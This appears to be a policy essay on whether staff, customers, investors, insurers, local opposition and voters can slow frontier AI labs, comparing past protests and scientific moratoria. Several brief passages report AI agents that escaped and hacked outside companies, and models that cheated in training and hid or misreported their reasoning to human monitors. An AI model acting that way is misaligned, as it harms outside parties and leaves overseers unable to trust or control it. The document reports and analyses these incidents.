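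## Can employees, customers and the public make a lab slow down?

Employees with no secret to reveal can still refuse to do the work. Customers can cancel, investors can sell, and a town can turn down a data centre. These groups differ in how much they can hurt a lab and how quickly.

| Who | What they can do | Cost to the lab | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign or refuse work | Skills that are hard to replace | Days, if many act together |
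| Customers | Cancel or switch | Revenue | Days for consumers, often a year for companies under contract |
| Investors | Sell shares, vote against managers | Dearer capital | Days for the share price, up to a year for a vote |
| Insurers | Charge more or exclude AI risks | Claims the lab must pay itself | The next renewal, usually within a year |
| Local communities | Oppose permits | Less compute than planned | One to three years |
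| Voters | Elect people who will change the law | Binding limits | Two years or more |

Employees can put pressure on a lab faster than customers or the public can. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, which brought Altman back. A minority has much less leverage. If a tenth of a lab's researchers left, it would still progress at about 94% of its former speed (0.9^0.55) in the simple model of research used earlier, or 97% if AI already did half the research labour. The lab would slow more if its best people left, but they might join a rival. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competitors offer top engineers pay in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Resignations over safety also often remove people who would have argued for caution inside the lab.

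### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies, employees of the leading labs published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asks the US government to back an international effort to build the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research. It doesn't ask anybody to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the key to the statement's success, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or when to act.

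akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that evening. It had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the software developer and blogger Willison. Many signers were very senior. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A rough count using LinkedIn staff numbers, which Mowshowitz quotes, puts the share who signed at about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind.

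Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

Management's support made the statement more impressive to outsiders but weaker as pressure. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that staff letters work when they press managers, as the one demanding Altman's return did, whereas this one tried to change government policy. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought it would help change policy because officials know they can't judge the technology themselves, and a public warning from experts makes it easier for them to justify acting.

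The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists critics' complaints about regulatory capture (companies shaping rules to suit themselves), virtue signalling and naivety about China, along with the objection that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made that last objection in September, after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sacks told the labs to slow down if they were scared and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Karpf, who thinks Amodei is sincere, complained that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

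Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants an international halt, thought the statement was far too soft. He argued that officials would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought a statement using the word "stop" would have lost many signers.

Supporters reply that a lab that slows alone falls behind less careful rivals, and that only a neutral body could verify that everyone had slowed. Experts explained the request this way to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The reply is a good one for a long slowdown, but Sacks is right about short ones, since Anthropic delayed a training run for six weeks in November without asking anyone. The charge of hypocrisy also has some support. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat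 proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### What followed the statement

Politicians took up the "Pacing the Frontier" petition within days. On 4 August Representative Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, used it to argue for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026). On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause and quoting each company's promise (Sanders, 2026). Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta had each said in 2025 that they would halt development at a critical level of risk if they lacked adequate safeguards. None of the three stopped development in response.

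The administration rejected the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. The White House accord, signed later that month, has no mechanism for slowing development. Four months after the statement, its signers had won much attention and some outside scrutiny of their labs, but not the international effort they had asked for.

Some signers lost patience, including Jacob Coxon, who signed in July and resigned from Anthropic in September. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left labs with similar warnings, but that this time important people still at the company agreed in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

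By late autumn, employees were also uneasy about release decisions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Models were getting better at cheating to earn a higher score in training, and some were hiding their reasoning or writing misleading accounts of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

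The sources were anonymous, and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model. Its statement came on 24 November, six days before Amodei announced the six-week delay. If the spokesperson meant the same delay, the article can't have caused it, though the staff's worries may have.

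### Customers want the product

Customers can make a lab reverse a decision quickly, but they rarely ask for slower progress. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, that many people had grown attached to. Users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

The biggest boycott so far was about politics and war. The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026 by asking people to cancel ChatGPT because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump group. It grew after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic was being punished for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Within a week Altman conceded that the deal had looked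 "opportunistic and sloppy" and added terms against domestic surveillance.

The organisers of the OpenAI boycott claimed that 1.5 million people had joined. If every one of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, less than 2% of its annual revenue at the time. Many of those who left went to Claude. A boycott of one lab gives its rivals more money to speed up their own work, so even a successful one may not slow frontier development.

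Some customers have pushed against a slowdown. Subscribers who filed an antitrust suit against four AI companies in September say coordinated slowing harms paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

### Investors and insurers

Shareholders have little formal power over several of the leading labs. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Shareholder proposals on AI have mostly asked for reports. One that asked Alphabet to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation won about 18% of the vote in 2024.

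Insurers have a financial reason to estimate AI risks correctly, but they may have little power to slow a lab, because one that can't buy enough insurance can set aside investors' money instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one company, but have much more trouble covering a fault in a widely used model, which could cause thousands of losses on the same day. OpenAI had reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors whose books it had copied.

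Sacks thinks that liability for defective products already gives labs enough reason to be careful. The EU is about to make that liability stricter. Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that the developer was negligent.

Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but badly for the largest ones, which could exceed what the company is worth or even leave nobody to sue. If a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion a year. But the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and the people it might harm bear the other 90%.

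### Petitions, blockades and hunger strikes

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right, and called them the broadest group ever to sign a letter about AI safety. No leading lab stopped work because of the statement, or because of the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4.

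Street protests have been small. In June 2025 about 60 people from PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt, gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking a promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety results. Sixty British politicians later backed the complaint, but Google kept the model on sale. Members of Stop AI, a more confrontational American group, have been arrested for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

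That September, Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic for about a month. In London, Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind until his health forced him to stop. Trazzi wanted the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop developing frontier models if the other labs did. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he said he thought so. His answer was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but a lab gives up nothing by promising to stop when everyone else does, and nobody has shown that the strike prompted the answer.

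### Blocking data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have had far more concrete results. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that opponents helped to block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, they helped to block or delay $98 billion of projects. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024. Together, the 25 would have used about 4.7 gigawatts of power.

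These figures overstate the effect on the labs. Developers often propose more sites than they mean to build, and many data centres have nothing to do with frontier AI. Developers may also move a blocked project elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon, and the developer carried on with a plan to build it outside the city limits. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that October and said it would look for another nearby.

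A statewide or national ban would be much harder to avoid. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national one. Like a halt to chip deliveries, a ban would leave a lab with less compute than it had planned. But installed chips would keep working, so the ban would do little in its first year or two, when some people at the labs expect the most dangerous advances. It would also push construction abroad, perhaps to countries with weaker rules.

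Most opponents of data centres are worried about electricity bills, water and noise rather than superintelligence. This makes the coalition bigger, but a developer can win over some opponents by paying for its own power station.

### What people tell pollsters

Americans say they want caution, and by large margins.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly with fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
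| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% backed fast development with little regulation |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes, 34% no |

Gallup's question ties speed to weaker rules, which makes speed less attractive, and the other poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Neither question included a specific downside for people to accept, such as more expensive services or a Chinese lead, so the polls are better evidence of what people want than of what they would give up for it.

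They also don't show how many people would change their vote. When Gallup asked people during 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone said AI. Suppose that, of 100,000 voters, 70,000 want a slowdown and 10,000 oppose one. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a politician who backs a slowdown gains 700 votes and loses 1,000, even though most voters agree with the policy.

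Electricity bills can affect how people vote. In November 2025, two Democrats in Republican-leaning Georgia won seats on the state's utility regulator with about 60% of the vote, after campaigning on rising bills and data centres. By September 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, Garekar found that Congress was under growing pressure over AI and data centres but lacked firm plans or the will to regulate.

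### Pressure to keep going

The AI industry spends heavily on elections to keep regulation light. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light, uniform national rules. Meta has put about $65 million into its own funds for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

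Lobbying probably helped weaken New York's RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. It also banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December only after negotiating changes that cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban. The ban was the part most likely to have slowed a lab.

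Many voters and employees also have money at stake. According to Axios, about a third of American household wealth is in shares that depend on optimism about AI, so a slowdown that hurt the market would hurt pension savers too. Lab employees have much more to lose. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a slowdown cut the company's value by a tenth. But an employee who has sold enough shares can afford to resign, so more of Anthropic's staff may do as Coxon did once the company's stock market listing lets them sell.

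Staff may have little time to use their leverage. Mowshowitz expects them to lose it over time, and the model of research above suggests the same, because a walkout matters less as AI does more of the work.

### Has public pressure slowed a lab?

No delay to a frontier training run or release can be confidently traced to public pressure. The clearest successes of such pressure changed other things, such as the terms of OpenAI's Pentagon contract or the location of a data centre. OpenAI paused training in July because its agents had escaped, and Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for Anthropic's November delay. Public alarm may have made these decisions easier to defend to investors. Staff opinion is a more plausible cause, but it is hard to separate from the views of executives who had signed the same statement.

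Comparing the labs doesn't settle whether staff pressure works. Anthropic had the highest share of signers and later delayed a run, as you would expect if staff pressure worked. But Anthropic was founded by people who worry about AI and has always attracted others who do, so that worry could explain both the signatures and the delay.

Better evidence would be a dated internal schedule for a training run, with messages showing that managers delayed it because of resignations, cancelled contracts or a coming vote. It would also help if a rival with the same technical problems but less pressure had gone ahead on time. Labs rarely publish such records, but courts can demand them. The antitrust plaintiffs have to show why several companies began talking about slowing down in the same few months, and they will want these messages if their case gets far enough.

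## When have protest and scientific moratoria stopped a technology?

No one has yet identified a frontier model that public pressure delayed, but campaigns against older technologies have had decades to produce results. Some nearly eliminated a technology in one country while it spread in others. Scientists have also declared moratoria, or temporary halts, on their own work.

| Case | Who pressed, and who decided | What stopped, and for how long | Where it continued | What else explains it |
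|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Environmental groups; Congress | Public money for Boeing's aircraft, permanently | Britain, France, Soviet Union | High costs, technical trouble |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Peace groups and scientists; three governments | Their tests above ground, permanently | Underground, and in France and China | Cuban missile crisis |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | A mass movement; President Reagan | No weapons programme directly | Both superpowers | A new Soviet leader |
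| US nuclear power, from the 1970s | Local groups; utilities and regulators | New orders, for about 30 years | France, Japan, later China | Cost, weak demand |
| German nuclear power, 2011–23 | Marchers and the Green party; the government | Every reactor | France and other neighbours | The Fukushima accident |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, from 1999 | Campaigners; governments and supermarkets | New approvals for five years, most planting ever since | The Americas | A food scandal, few benefits for shoppers |
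| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading biologists; their colleagues | Two kinds of experiment, for seven months | Nowhere known | A small field, fear of regulation |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Worried scientists; the White House | Federal money for some virus studies, for three years | Private and foreign labs, exempted projects | Accidents in government labs |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Scientists; national governments | Nearly all attempts at pregnancy | One Chinese project, in 2018 | Safety problems, other ways to avoid disease |
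| SCoPEx, 2021 | Indigenous and environmental groups; Harvard | One geoengineering project, permanently | Small private releases | Few people stood to profit |

### Projects that were already in trouble

In March 1971 the US Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop paying for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that had received over $1 billion of public money. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against it. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, thinks technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more. But public dislike of the noise also made the aircraft a worse investment. In 1964 the government had subjected Oklahoma City to about eight sonic booms a day for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never get used to them. An airliner that had to slow down over land to avoid sonic booms would have had far fewer profitable routes.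 Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service.

Nuclear power in the United States was also in decline before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Slower growth in electricity demand and higher interest rates accounted for much of the fall.

Opposition did make the decline worse. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold. The industry then built fewer plants, so it had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Regulation probably caused only part of the tenfold increase, because bad management and expensive loans also raised costs.

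Protesters had the most direct influence where a plant needed somebody's permission. After Three Mile Island, regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that the area around the new Shoreham plant on Long Island could not be evacuated safely, and refused to take part in a plan. This refusal was enough to hold up the licence, so the county didn't have to prove that the reactor was dangerous. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

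After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum and Italy shut its remaining reactors, while France kept building. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the US and West Germany, and argued that their results depended heavily on political institutions. France's centralised state gave opponents few ways to block a plant, while American opponents could use hearings, courts and state governments.

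Germany closed its nuclear reactors even though they were profitable. In 2010 the government had extended their operating lives, which Harrison says was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Large protests followed in Germany, the Greens threatened to win state elections, and Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed the extension. The last reactors closed in April 2023, despite an energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The accident explains the timing, but the protesters also had the support of the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for 30 years.

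### How Europe turned against modified crops

Opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain between 1996 and 1999, even though campaigners had no GM accident to cite. Two events that didn't involve GM crops helped them. In 1996 British officials admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and in 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep.

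British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998 and 1999. In June 1999 five European governments said they would block new approvals until the rules were stricter. Approvals resumed in 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. But GM farming in the EU never recovered, and by 2018 EU farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the US.

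The biotech companies had plenty of money. Harrison reports that they spent over $140 million on US lobbying from 1998 to 2003, and that Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign. But the first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, so European shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing them. By contrast, more than a billion people already use AI. The AI industry also spends faster. Its largest political fund raised nearly as much in 2025 alone as the biotech companies spent on US lobbying in about five years.

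### Campaigns against the bomb

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Under growing public pressure, the US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the next month.

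A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis helped bring it about, as did each side's ability to detect such tests from far away. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the US carried out about two thirds of all its tests after signing. France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The campaign against testing ended most of the fallout that had frightened people, but the superpowers went on designing new weapons.

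The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s wanted both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, voters in nine states backed a freeze, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting one. Reagan had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he later told the protesters "I'm with you". He still began deploying new missiles in Europe in November 1983. A 1987 treaty got rid of those missiles, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Public pressure probably made Reagan more eager to negotiate, but he needed a Soviet leader who would agree.

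A movement against nuclear testing in Soviet Kazakhstan, started in 1989 under the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, had a more immediate effect. According to Harrison, it forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned that year. The test site closed in 1991. The Soviet state was collapsing by then, which must have contributed.

### The biologists who stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. When Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, another biologist objected, and the laboratory dropped it. By 1973 a new method had made it easy to produce recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different species.

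In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria drug resistance they didn't already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's group also advised caution in joining animal DNA to plasmids but didn't ask scientists to stop doing it.

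According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), everyone seems to have complied with the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, although no law required it. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions for different levels of risk. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, required its grantees to follow its version of the rules. Companies didn't have to follow them but mostly did.

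Several things made restraint easier. The field was small, its most famous members had asked for the pause, and everybody expected it to be short. The scientists also feared that Congress would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. On the last night a law professor told them what might happen if their research hurt someone, and Grace reports that this frightened many of them into agreeing on rules the next day.

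There was also little money at stake at first, though that changed quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. According to Yi, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new safety rules in a race to clone the gene for insulin. The organisers had left military uses off the agenda, and Soviet delegates joined the consensus while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

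The feared organisms turned out to be largely harmless, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a real danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions prevent half of them, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. AI developers would face the same problem with a model that could cause a catastrophe by escaping once.

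### Pauses that depended on funding or a definition

In 2012 two research groups revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts that flu researchers then agreed to stop such gain-of-function research (experiments that give a virus new abilities) for a year.

In October 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals (HHS, *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research*). The pause generally didn't cover flu surveillance, and it didn't bind foreign laboratories or privately funded American ones. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that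 it affected 21 projects already under way, and that officials later exempted 10 of them.

The pause also depended on how officials defined the research. The campaign group US Right to Know reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an NIH committee decided some work on hybrid coronaviruses fell outside the definition. Some of the viruses later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes. Officials maintain that the definition didn't cover the work, but critics disagree. Auditors who had to separate AI safety research from capability research would face similar arguments.

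NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a system for reviewing risky proposals one by one replaced it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" again until they had a new policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing one.

Scientists were quick to ask for restraint on heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2015 leading researchers urged colleagues not to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though laboratory research could continue. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that other researchers had known about the project and didn't stop it. A Chinese court sentenced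 He Jiankui to three years in prison.

After the scandal, some scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, but other leading researchers thought it unnecessary, and later reports from national academies and the World Health Organization didn't recommend one. National laws have probably done more to prevent pregnancies with edited embryos. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited these pregnancies, five of them with possible exceptions. Since late 2015, Congress has also barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials involving them. Parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by screening embryos instead, so few people have an urgent reason to break the rules.

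### SCoPEx, the flight that never happened

Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release a small amount of dust high in the atmosphere to study whether reflecting sunlight could cool the Earth. Its first balloon flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would only have tested equipment. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and several environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. About a month later, the project's advisory committee recommended delaying it. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

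This is strong evidence that protest stopped something, because the decision came soon after the letter and the flight posed little physical danger. But a university was easy to pressure, since nobody had invested billions of dollars and no government thought it was in a race.

No law prevented others from doing similar work. A start-up called Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and in 2025 a British government agency began funding outdoor experiments. AI Impacts points out that the taboo on the subject had depended on a small community of climate scientists. After one prominent figure broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

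### Measuring the effect of protest

Harrison tried to estimate how much protest changed the chance of each outcome:

| Outcome | Added probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SCoPEx cancelled | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on GM approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards the freeze campaign | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| The arms treaties that followed the freeze campaign | 5–15 |

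These are informed guesses by Harrison, who spent only a few hours on most of the cases and has taken part in AI protests. Still, the ranking is plausible. Protest seems to have mattered most where one institution could refuse on its own and least where two superpowers had to agree.

Social scientists have firmer evidence about how protest affects elections. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2013) studied the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the US on 15 April 2009. It compared places where rain kept people at home with places where it didn't, a difference that was more or less due to chance. Each additional protester brought Republicans an estimated 7 to 14 extra votes in the 2010 elections. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones raised the Democratic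 vote in nearby counties, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. Protest can therefore change who wins an election, and its effect depends on the tactics used, but neither study shows that the winners will then restrict a technology.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. One candidate is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts doubts that anyone was very tempted, since a drug company wouldn't have captured most of the value of the lives saved. AI labs, however, expect to capture a great deal of the value they create.

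### The trouble with famous examples

Lists like these can make restraint look easier than it is. Suppose campaigners oppose 100 technologies and succeed against 10. A writer who remembers eight of the successes and four of the failures will report a success rate of 67%, when the true rate is 10%. Harrison deliberately looked for cases where protest might have worked. That is a sensible way to learn how protest works, but it can't show how often protest succeeds.

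Such lists leave out failures like *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF). From 1980 the US government funded no IVF research, because the ethics board that had to approve it no longer existed. Private clinics carried on with patients' money, and the first American IVF baby was born in December 1981. Asilomar gets far more attention, but Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts only two clear cases of scientists calling a moratorium until they could meet to discuss the risks, and several weaker candidates.

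A different bias makes restraint look rarer than it is. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people forget the dangerous weapons nobody built, such as radiological "death dust" and a planned bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Elsewhere, Maas says he has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment, many of which need more study. Some of these technologies will probably turn out to have been delayed or abandoned because they didn't work well enough. For example, Maas attributes the early electric car's decline partly to the idea that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

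### How frontier AI compares

Opponents of nuclear plants and GM crops could concentrate on approvals that developers needed. Regulators also tend to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful and rarely for delaying something good. An American lab needs no licence to train a model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 AI incidents and judged that in 506 of them stopping the system was technically possible but nobody had the authority to order it or carry it out. The technology to stop the system was missing in only 126. Those incidents include public-sector systems such as facial recognition in a metro, so they are weak evidence about how to stop a training run, but the same gap in authority exists at frontier labs. A licensing requirement would probably help campaigners more than another march.

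AI has had several alarming incidents, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, but none with the visible human cost of Chernobyl. The GM campaign suggests that a campaign can succeed without a catastrophe. Waiting for one would also be a poor plan, since the worst AI accident might leave nobody able to respond. Even a huge shock may have only a brief effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how the atomic bomb briefly made radical proposals for international control seem possible after 1945, before they failed.

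**Substitutes.** Germany could replace nuclear power with coal and gas, and Europeans could eat ordinary maize instead of genetically modified maize. If a rule stops only new training, AI customers can keep using existing models, as the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) would permit. But a lab has no substitute for being ahead of its rivals. Restraint may also become less popular as people and businesses grow dependent on each new generation of models.

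The technologies that were stopped had little military value, and this is where AI looks least like them. Armies had little use for genetically modified maize or Harvard's solar geoengineering balloon. Campaigns against nuclear weapons changed where governments tested them and helped bring about some treaties, but did not eliminate the weapons. The Pentagon already has frontier models on its classified networks, and US officials regularly cite China as a reason not to slow down.

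AI resembles the successful cases in that only a few companies can train frontier models and even fewer can make the chips. But the small size of the whole field helped at Asilomar, and AI has many thousands of researchers with careers and shares at stake. Software is also harder to contain than reactors. Vermeer describes how American export controls on encryption products collapsed in the 1990s, having hurt American companies without stopping determined users from getting strong encryption.

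European campaigners could also keep GM crops out of France without persuading farmers in Iowa to stop growing them. But people who fear that AI could escape human control need every capable country to hold back, since success in one country might only move the dangerous work to another.

A pause in AI may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Nuclear engineers learned more slowly when construction stopped, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power can keep growing while AI development is on hold, so a country that cheated later would reach the frontier sooner. Better algorithms would have a similar effect. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by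 a factor of 243 over a five-year pause, and a model that once took 290 days to train at a 10-megawatt site would take just over one day. The pause would therefore have to slow research on algorithms too, which is much harder to detect than a reactor or a field of maize.
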